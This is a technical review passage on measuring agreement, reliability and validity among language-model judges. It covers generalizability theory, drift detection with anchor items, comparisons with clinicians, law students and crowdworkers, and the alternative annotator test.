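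The remedy is to bootstrap by cluster. The evaluators draw whole scenarios at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set. They recalculate the coefficient and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Magis-Bench* similarly resamples by examination, 10,000 times, to get intervals for its scores, though not for its agreement coefficients. The interval is 6.34 to 7.56 for the best model and 4.89 to 6.16 for the one in sixth place. These intervals are rough because there are only eight examinations to draw from. Zhao and colleagues resample pairs of answers rather than single verdicts, for a similar reason.

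Two sentences are enough to report the example with mostly passes in full: "Two judges each passed 90 of 100 independent items and gave the same verdict on 90% of the items (agreement was 0.94 on passes and 0.50 on fails). Cohen's kappa was 0.44, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.73."

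## Why judges disagree

An agreement coefficient measures how often judges differ, but the remedy depends on why they differ. More runs will help if a judge's verdicts vary at random, but not if two judges understand "faithful" differently, in which case someone has to rewrite the rubric. The table lists six sources of disagreement with a check for each.

| Source | Check |
|---|---|
| Randomness within one judge | Repeat the identical call |
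| Order or wording | Swap the answers, or rephrase the instructions |
| Different strictness | Compare pass rates or average scores |
| Different readings of the rubric | Compare the judges' reasons |
| Lack of ability | Plant known errors and count how many each judge finds |
| Items on which informed people differ | Collect several expert labels for each item |

Repeating the call should come first, because a verdict that changes when the answers swap places might have changed anyway.

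### Randomness within one judge

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the judges labeled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same judge was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. Alpha was lower for all three on MT-Bench conversations, where even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the items. These judges sampled their replies at random. Ayyagari's newer judges, which ran at temperature zero, changed their verdicts much less often.

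Switching off random sampling makes a judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. On the summaries, single runs of Qwen with sampling had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on the two labels) of 79.4%. A majority vote over three runs raised this to 80.6%, while a run without sampling got 79.2%. The other two judges showed the same pattern. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that gaining consistency means losing accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that voting helps, because for every judge the loss was no larger than the standard deviation between runs with sampling.

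*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimated how many repeated runs a majority vote needs. It ran each comparison 50 times, then drew smaller groups of runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11.

That average combines two very different groups of questions. For the 14 stable questions, 3 runs were enough for 95%. For the other 15, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Running every question 11 times would waste calls on the stable ones and still leave many of the others unsettled. The 50-run majority is a stable verdict, but it may be wrong. Because the study shuffled the order of the answers between runs, its flips include order effects as well as randomness.

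Technical faults can hide the randomness in judges' replies. In an experiment in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned an exact copy of the earlier reply, because the service relaying the calls had cached it. This would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the caching only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response.

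### Order and wording

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the two answers in each pair in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. This changed 32.0% of the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four judges from the developer MiniMax. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant would not correct it.

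To measure the effect of wording, evaluators have to paraphrase the scoring instructions while keeping the responses fixed. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two judges on ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning. Each judge ran 20 times per question with each prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a narrow majority over 20 runs can easily reverse.

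### Strictness or a different reading

Judges may disagree because some are stricter than others, which shows up as a difference in their pass rates. If they also rank the items differently, strictness doesn't fully explain the disagreement, and they may be interpreting the rubric differently.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares alpha with rank correlation for three judges: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. The judges graded 200 outputs on each metric. Agreement was lowest on Noise Sensitivity, which measures how far irrelevant material leads a model into error, with an alpha of 0.42. The rank correlation on that metric was 0.43, and it would have been high if the judges had differed only in strictness. Alpha and the rank correlation were within 0.04 of each other on every metric, so the judges were ordering the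 outputs differently.

Randomness was not the main cause either. On Noise Sensitivity, GPT-4o mini's scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.054 over ten runs. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.221, which is about 4 times as large, or about 17 times as large in terms of variance.

Individual cases showed that the judges' average Faithfulness scores differed because they defined faithfulness differently, not simply because GPT-4o mini was stricter. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score to 90% of the outputs. It marked answers as unfaithful unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, even when the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted links that the source only implied.

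A judge's strictness on one task doesn't predict its strictness on another. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental-health support. Evaluators therefore have to measure each judge's strictness on their own test items.

### Lack of ability and unclear items

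Evaluators can test a judge's ability by inserting known errors into good outputs and counting how many it catches, or by using a benchmark with known answers. On one such benchmark, LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 picked the better answer in 90.0% of pairs and Qwen3 1.7B in 46.3%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. When these two judges disagree on an LLMBar pair, the smaller one is usually wrong.

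A judge's ability on one dataset may not carry over to another. Qwen3 32B was 21.5 points more accurate than Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, but a point less accurate on PandaLM, a broader set of pairs. No judge in the study came first on all four datasets.

Informed people disagree about some items, so even a perfect judge could not match all of them. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, three experts who rated summaries for the SummEval benchmark agreed more on factual consistency (alpha of 0.80) than on relevance (0.40). Low agreement between judges on relevance may therefore be largely due to the question they are asked.

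Comparing judges with people helps show whether disagreement comes from the judges or the task. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.920 for the human annotators and 0.753 for the best judge, so the judges have clear room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, a set of technical answers with three grades, kappa was only 0.562 for the people and 0.620 for the best judge, so a better judge would probably not remove much of the disagreement.

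This check requires several labels per item from people who know the subject. With only one label, evaluators can't tell an unclear item from a human mistake. Of about 2,400 MT-Bench examples, only 761 have votes from two or more people. On SummEval, agreement between experts and crowd workers (alpha) never exceeded 0.247, so pooling their labels would have made many items look more ambiguous than the experts found them.

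### A worked variance decomposition

The separate checks don't show how much each source contributes. Researchers measure this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variance in scores among its sources. In the simplest version, every judge grades every answer more than once. Here is an invented example with five answers, two judges and two runs, on a scale from 0 to 10.

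| Answer | Judge A, two runs | Judge B, two runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9 | 6, 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10, 8 | 5, 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 7, 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 2, 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Randomness is one reason judges disagree. Of the ten pairs of runs, six have scores 2 points apart, a variance of 2, and four have identical scores, a variance of 0. The average variance between runs is therefore 1.2.

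The judges also differ in strictness. Judge A averages 1 point above the overall mean, and Judge B averages 1 point below it. If this were the only difference between them, A would average 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3 on the five answers. It actually averages 9, 9, 4, 5 and 3, which differs from the expected values by 0, +1, −2, +1 and 0. B's averages differ from their expected values by the same amounts in the opposite direction. These differences are the *interaction* between judge and answer.

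Analysis of variance converts each set of differences into a mean square. For the interaction, the squared departures add up to 12. Multiplying by 2 runs and dividing by 4 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 6. Each mean square also includes variance from the sources below it, which must be subtracted before dividing by the number of scores in each average.

| Source | Mean square | Variance | Share |
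|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 26 | (26 − 6) / 4 = 5.0 | 50% |
| Strictness | 20 | (20 − 6) / 10 = 1.4 | 14% |
| Interaction of judge and answer | 6 | (6 − 1.2) / 2 = 2.4 | 24% |
| Randomness between runs | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12% |

Half the variance comes from differences between answers that both judges detect, or from biases they share. The interaction between judge and answer combines the effects of different readings of the rubric and differences in the judges' ability, so someone still has to look at the cases to separate the two effects. Answer 3 is the one to check first, because the more lenient judge gave it the lower average score. In practice, five answers would be far too few to estimate these shares of the variance reliably.

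The shares also help in choosing between adding judges and repeating runs. Strictness doesn't affect the ranking of answers if the same judges grade all of them. In that case, running one judge ten times leaves an error variance of 2.4 + 1.2/10, or 2.52. Running two judges once each leaves (2.4 + 1.2)/2, or 1.80, with a fifth of the calls.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language-model ratings, distinguishes two reliability coefficients that differ in how they treat strictness, as the two versions of the ICC do. The *generalizability coefficient*, used for rankings, ignores strictness. For one run of one judge in the example, it is 5/(5 + 2.4 + 1.2), or 0.58. The *dependability coefficient*, used for absolute scores, counts strictness as error and is 5/10, or 0.50. The tutorial also treats the prompt as a source of variance, which requires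 grading every item under several wordings. One run per judge and item is not enough to separate randomness from interaction.

### What remains after averaging

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, which changes the shares considerably. Suppose that a model gives m answers to each of n questions, and that K judges from a pool of T grade all of them. Zhu and colleagues derive the variance of the model's average score:

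variance = σ²(questions)/n + σ²(answers)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judges)/K] × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The first three terms shrink as the number of questions grows. The last term, for differences in the judges' average scores, shrinks only as judges are added, and it is zero when the panel includes the whole pool.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these terms using five models, which also served as the judges. On MT-Bench, each model answered 80 questions ten times, and every judge graded every answer. By their estimates, differences between judges account for 18% to 29% of the variance in a single score, depending on the model under test. When one judge grades one answer per question, these differences account for over 94% of the variance in the 80-question average. For Qwen 2.5 7B, averaging over the 80 questions reduces the question variance from 1.53 to 0.019, but the judge variance stays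 at 0.95.

The differences between judges varied by model, so they affected the ranking. Compared with the panel's average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen 1.14 points lower but GPT-5.2 only 0.23 points lower. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges. Each answer goes to one judge, in turn, so every judge grades an equal share and their average differences cancel out. This takes no more calls than using a single judge. To test the method, they drew 5,000 subsamples of their full data, with five judge calls per question, and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice.

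| Assignment of judges | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer per question | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 20.0% |

Success here means only matching the full panel. The residual also combines run-to-run randomness with interactions between judges and questions, so the study can't show which is larger.

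Anand ran every judge three times and could separate them. The study covers 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts), nine judges and about 350,000 verdicts. It isolates the interaction between system and judge, the part that changes rankings however many questions there are. With a single judge, the generalizability coefficient can never exceed

σ²(systems) / (σ²(systems) + σ²(system × judge))

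When judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, this ceiling was 0.600 across all nine judges and 0.798 across the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an old model and a duplicate of one already in the panel. When four judges instead compared each system's answer with a fixed baseline answer, the ceiling was 0.986. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 11 systems, but it suggests that judges disagree much more about what score an answer deserves than about which of two answers is better.

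### Disagreement as a test of the instructions

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's prompt, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for some questions, while keeping the same judges, systems and questions. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the interaction between system and judge fell by more than half relative to the real differences between systems. Anand made all three changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

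Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, treated disagreement as evidence about OpenAI's model specification, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The researchers, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and other organizations, generated requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, then tested whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the full specification and labelled every response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

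Across 5,000 responses, Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement, because Gemini and o3 flagged nearly the same share of responses but disagreed on 23.2% of them.

One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge, o3, passed the response because everything in it was accurate. Another, Claude, failed it because leaving out established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. The specification was unclear about whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy.

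In another case, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm and got a simplified educational example. This time Claude passed the response, and o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Since Claude was stricter than o3 in one case and more lenient in the other, a difference in overall strictness can't explain both disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues say they checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights, but they give no count. The requests were also designed to create conflicts, so judges may well agree more often on ordinary ones. The disagreement still had a large effect on the results. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models failed on 9.7% if a majority of judges had to flag each response, and on 49.4% if one judge was enough.

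A judge's written reasons may not be the cause of its verdict. A stronger test of whether a rule's wording caused the disagreement is to rewrite the rule, for example by stating whether omissions count, and have the same judges grade the same responses again. If disagreement falls by more than it usually varies between repeat runs, the wording was at least partly responsible.

### When scores move over time

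If a company monitors a product with a language-model judge and the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. A judge can change when the provider updates the model or the team edits the scoring prompt. In an audit by Anand, fewer than four in ten papers pinned a version of the judge.

Evaluators who replace a judge can have the old and new judges grade the same stored outputs. They should compare individual verdicts as well as averages. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in *Who Drifted* (2026), average scores on a set of assistant responses changed by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two judges gave the same score to only 63% to 83% of the responses, depending on the criterion.

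Li designed a method for detecting unannounced changes to a judge. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of *anchor* items. The current judge then re-scores one of these at regular intervals, mixed in with the live traffic. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, because their text and labels never change. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

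It is hard to decide how much variation to attribute to chance when the monitor checks the data after every score. A common approach is to repeatedly apply an ordinary significance test to the most recent scores. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

The alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by

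1 + λ(q − g)

where g is the current gap between judge and human, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. This bet gains when the judge becomes harsher, and a second one with the sign reversed gains when it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

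A separate monitor tracks the product's scores and raises an alarm if they fall. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the *guard window*), the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the product changed. The guard window is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the product alarm first.

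Li tested the method in simulated streams of 1,200 assistant responses, re-scoring one of 200 anchors every five items. The method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 runs. This switch is the easier case, because the new judge was more lenient on average and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

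A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. The method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the stricter prompt lowered the scores more, and the method was right in all 120 runs with the wider window. The system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every item.

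In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, but the method still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. A real fall in quality can therefore stay hidden until the team has addressed the problem with the judge. The anchors test the judge only on the kinds of item they contain, so a change that affects only a new type of request would not set off the alarm. If people's standards shift, the old labels are no longer a valid reference, and the team needs to collect new ones.

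## When judges agree but measure the wrong thing

Removing every source of disagreement from a panel would not make its verdicts right. The inference from "the judges agree" to "the verdict is right" depends on three premises:

- Each judge is right more often than not on this kind of item.
- The judges make their errors independently.
- The judges respond to the quality that the evaluators want to measure.

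Agreement is strong evidence when each judge is usually right and the judges' errors are independent. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pass/fail items, whichever label is correct, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. If each judge is right on only 40% of items, a unanimous verdict is right just 23% of the time. Errors are often not independent, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

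The third premise is easy to overlook because a judge can satisfy the first without it. If 90% of the outputs are good, a judge that always says "pass" is right 90% of the time. Its copies agree with it on every output, yet the verdicts contain no information about the outputs. Kappa gives some protection against this because it is undefined (0 divided by 0) when both judges give every output the same label. But a judge that passes every answer longer than 200 words uses both labels, and two copies of it have a kappa of 1. This judge has perfect *reliability*, because its verdicts stay the same across runs and copies. It has *validity*, meaning its verdicts measure the intended quality, only if the evaluators wanted to measure length.

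### Do verdicts change when they should?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested the third premise by making small edits to scientific claims. The judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the format, left the correct verdict as it was. Others changed it, for example by turning "some" into "all" or deleting a "may". The study uses two measures:

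S (stability) = share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict

R (responsiveness) = share of meaningful edits after which the judge changes its verdict

A judge is valid only if S and R are both high. The judge that always returns "pass" has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, but the average of S and R would be 0.5 for each.

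Stability (S) and responsiveness (R) are measured on separate sets of edits, so a judge's score on one puts no limit on its score on the other. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any pair of values s and r, a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and changes it with probability r after a meaningful one. The two measures might still be correlated among real judges.

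Three people labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, because if a model had decided which edits were meaningful, the experiment would only have compared models with one another. Any two of the labellers agreed on an average of 85.2% of the pairs. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged. They dropped both kinds of harmless edit that made sentences longer, because the labellers disagreed too often about whether the additions changed the claim. The stability measurement therefore doesn't cover length bias, one of the best-known biases in judges.

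The researchers turned the judges' grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept each judge's S at 0.90 or above. The first column of figures shows how often a judge repeated its grade when given the same item again at temperature zero.

| Judge | Same grade on repeat | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 83% | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.968 | 0.408 |
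| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 98% | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Mean | | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the meaningful ones, so they responded to the quality in question but missed about two thirds of the meaningful changes. They most often caught edits that strengthened a quantifier or extended the claim to another field (44.5% each), and least often caught edits that removed a hedge (21.0%). A panel of these judges could easily agree to pass an overconfident claim.

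Repeatability was a poor guide to responsiveness. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable judge and the most responsive, while Llama 4 Scout was the least responsive despite being among the most repeatable. Randomness alone doesn't explain Haiku's high responsiveness, because random changes would also have appeared after harmless edits, but Haiku kept its verdict after 91.7% of those.

All seven judges are low-cost models, so stronger ones may do better. Chen and colleagues describe the study as covering four domains, but the edits are all to scientific claims and the results aren't split by domain. Their theory gives no reason to expect voting or repeated runs to raise R, but they have not yet tested either method.

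### Labels and rubrics as safeguards

Comparing judges with reference labels may not show whether they measure the right thing, because some labels are partly predictable from style. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. On four public benchmarks, the best predictor picked the answer labelled as better in 54.7% to 67.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer matches the label in 59.7% of pairs. Short character sequences carry some content, so the predictors didn't use style alone. Still, a judge could match the labels on these benchmarks more than half the time without assessing what the answers said.

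A detailed rubric doesn't ensure that judges use it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four older judges grade Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the scores correlated above 0.93. Good answers are often good in several ways, but correlations this high suggest that the five scores contained little more information than one.

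The researchers also checked how well the five scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. The scores left 26.2% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90.5% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with reasoning switched off. The unexplained variance came from noise or from something the rubric didn't mention. Once the benchmark converted verdicts into ratings, as it usually does, the fit was almost perfect (an R² of 0.998), so the problem wasn't visible in the final ranking.

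### Judges and experts in medicine and law

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared a panel of model judges with clinicians. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with chatbots, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. An appropriate reply would acknowledge that information was missing instead of giving a confident answer. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50 conversations, and the same four models then judged the 200 replies. On average, two judges agreed on 88% of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa for the panel was 0.65.

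Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of them and the other 70%, while the judges accepted between 66% and 84%. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician by more than sampling error would explain, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. All four judges accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those and the other rejected 5.

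The judges agreed most on the prompts where they were furthest from the clinicians. Afrasyab sorted the prompts by whether the deletion had removed information needed for an answer. Where it had, all four judges gave the same verdict on 88% of replies, compared with 65% where the question was still answerable. But their average acceptance rate was 30 points above the stricter clinician's in the first group and 14 points above in the second. For the other clinician, the gaps were 10 points and about zero. These groups contain only 30 and 20 labelled replies, and the sorting was Afrasyab's own, so a larger study is needed to confirm the pattern.

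The choice of judge also changed how safe a model appeared. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies overconfident and ranked second of the four models. The three judges from other providers rated 30% of its replies overconfident, and it ranked third when each model was scored only by other providers' judges. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, which explains part of this 16-point gap. Adjusting for that leaves a gap of about 11 points, and the sample is too small to rule out chance for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, the judges' tendency to favour replies from their own provider was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The ranking from all four judges stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab removed.

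The 50 labelled replies came from only 33 prompts. In 24 of those prompts, the deletion cut a word in half. Seven of the 33 were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which caution about missing information may not be the right standard. Some of the disagreement with clinicians may therefore come from badly formed items.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 assessed the cases under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how comprehensively each assessment carried out the four steps of the Court's test. The model judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Yet each model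 judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against the judges than they look. The students gave mostly high marks and were within one point of one another 87% of the time, so their low alpha partly reflects a lack of variety in the scores. A noisy standard also limits how well any judge can match it:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

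If one student's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k students' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Using the alpha of 0.09 as r gives a reliability of 0.23 for three students, so even a perfect judge would correlate with their average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not so far below that.

The contrast in agreement also disappears on the other rating scale, conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. Both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order, but they differed about where the assessments were weakest. The students found the most serious problems in the last step, deciding whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society. Under two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step before it, deciding whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. The ratings cover only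 22 cases under one article of the Convention.

### Which people set the standard

The two clinicians' acceptance rates were 18 points apart, so a judge's apparent leniency depended on which of them it was compared with. The choice of human raters can make a much larger difference. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Across the four qualities they rated, the judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowdworkers.

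The crowdworkers' ratings weren't random, since one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the group averages had reliabilities of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both groups would have passed a reliability check. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' average no better than the judge did (0.01 to 0.07). Using a more capable judge didn't help either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times larger, the mean correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

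Narayanan then calculated how much of the variance in each group's scores depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than chance would produce. The news article being summarised explained more of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores (11% to 16%). Their ratings are therefore of little use for ranking the systems, which is the usual purpose of such data.

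This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, which would tend to increase their agreement. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges. But it shows that "agrees with humans" is an incomplete claim unless the evaluators say which humans and how they rated.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with suitable people, evaluators need a rule for deciding when a judge is close enough to them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the judge with individual annotators. At least three people label a shared set of items, usually 50 to 100. The evaluators leave out one person at a time and check, item by item, whether the judge or that person better matches the others. They then calculate two shares:

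ρ(judge) = share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does

ρ(person) = share of items on which the person matches the others at least as well as the judge does

Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested values of ε are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for running several tests, a judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

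Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge matches the others better than an expert does on 12, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so ρ(judge) is 0.80 and ρ(person) is 0.88. With an ε of 0.2, the judge passes the test (p = 0.02), although it did worse than the expert more often than it did better. With an ε of 0.1, it fails (p = 0.36). Passing would mean that the judge was an acceptable substitute at the price, and readers need to know ε to interpret the result.

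Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from the time of GPT-4o. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets under some prompt, but none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. On SummEval, no model passed without examples in the prompt, but two passed with four examples. A majority vote across several models and prompts did no better than a single model given examples.

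The test can't show whether the annotators are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the judge with the best possible score always predicts the annotators' majority label, or their average for numerical scores. If the annotators share a mistake, the best-scoring judge repeats it, and a judge that avoids it scores lower. With SummEval's two groups of annotators, the best judge for one group would be a poor judge for the other.

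A judge that hardly distinguishes between items can also do well if one label is very common. The experts gave 89% of SummEval's summaries the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral 7B gave similarly high marks and passed the test for that quality. The other models gave the top mark only about 30% of the time. Over the whole dataset, Mistral's correlation with the experts was just 0.12. The paper suggests giving rare labels more weight to correct for this.

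Researchers could make the test easier to pass by choosing careless annotators, so they need to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. Majority labels are also a doubtful standard for subjective tasks. One annotator from the group targeted by a remark may recognise an insult that the others miss, and the ordinary test penalises a judge for agreeing with that annotator.

A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works when different people have labelled different items. It repeatedly draws human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares the mixed group's agreement with that of the humans alone. The judge passes if the mixed group's agreement is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the setups tested. This version still measures whether a judge preserves whatever the annotators have in common.

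### Why low agreement is still a warning

Reliability still matters, because very noisy verdicts cannot be valid. The square-root limit applies to model judges as well as to people. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.33 between repeated runs, so the correlation between a single run and any fixed quality of those summaries could not exceed about 0.57.

Disagreement between different judges also sets a minimum on their errors. If an item has one correct label, two judges can give it different labels only if at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 40% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 40%, so at least one judge is wrong on 20% or more. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. High agreement sets no such limit, because two judges that never disagree can share any error rate from 0% to 100%.

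The warning is less clear when the low figure is a reliability coefficient, since the items may be responsible for it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* demonstrates this with KR-20, a coefficient that needs only one judge's yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/σ²)

K is the number of points on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers that get a "yes" on point j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is high when answers that get a "yes" on one point tend to get it on the others too.

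In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten points each and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. The answers were built from known points, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, even though 4.72% of Haiku's verdicts were wrong. Haiku's total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals, above the maximum of 0.72 that the square-root limit would give if 0.52 were Haiku's reliability.

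In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge's errors can raise KR-20 if they follow a pattern. Random errors at Haiku's rate would have reduced KR-20 to 0.47 on average, but the actual value was 0.52 because Haiku's errors were concentrated in particular questions and answers.

A low coefficient may therefore mean only that the answers are too similar, as with the law students' ratings. Evaluators with correct labels for some items can calculate the same coefficient on those labels. If it is just as low, the low value is not evidence against the judge. Evaluators without labels can reword the instructions and measure how much the verdicts change, but this doesn't measure how often the judge is right.

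## Shared errors and the effective number of judges

A panel is useful because when one judge makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. If they all get the same items wrong, so does the majority, and adding more judges of the same kind won't help.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

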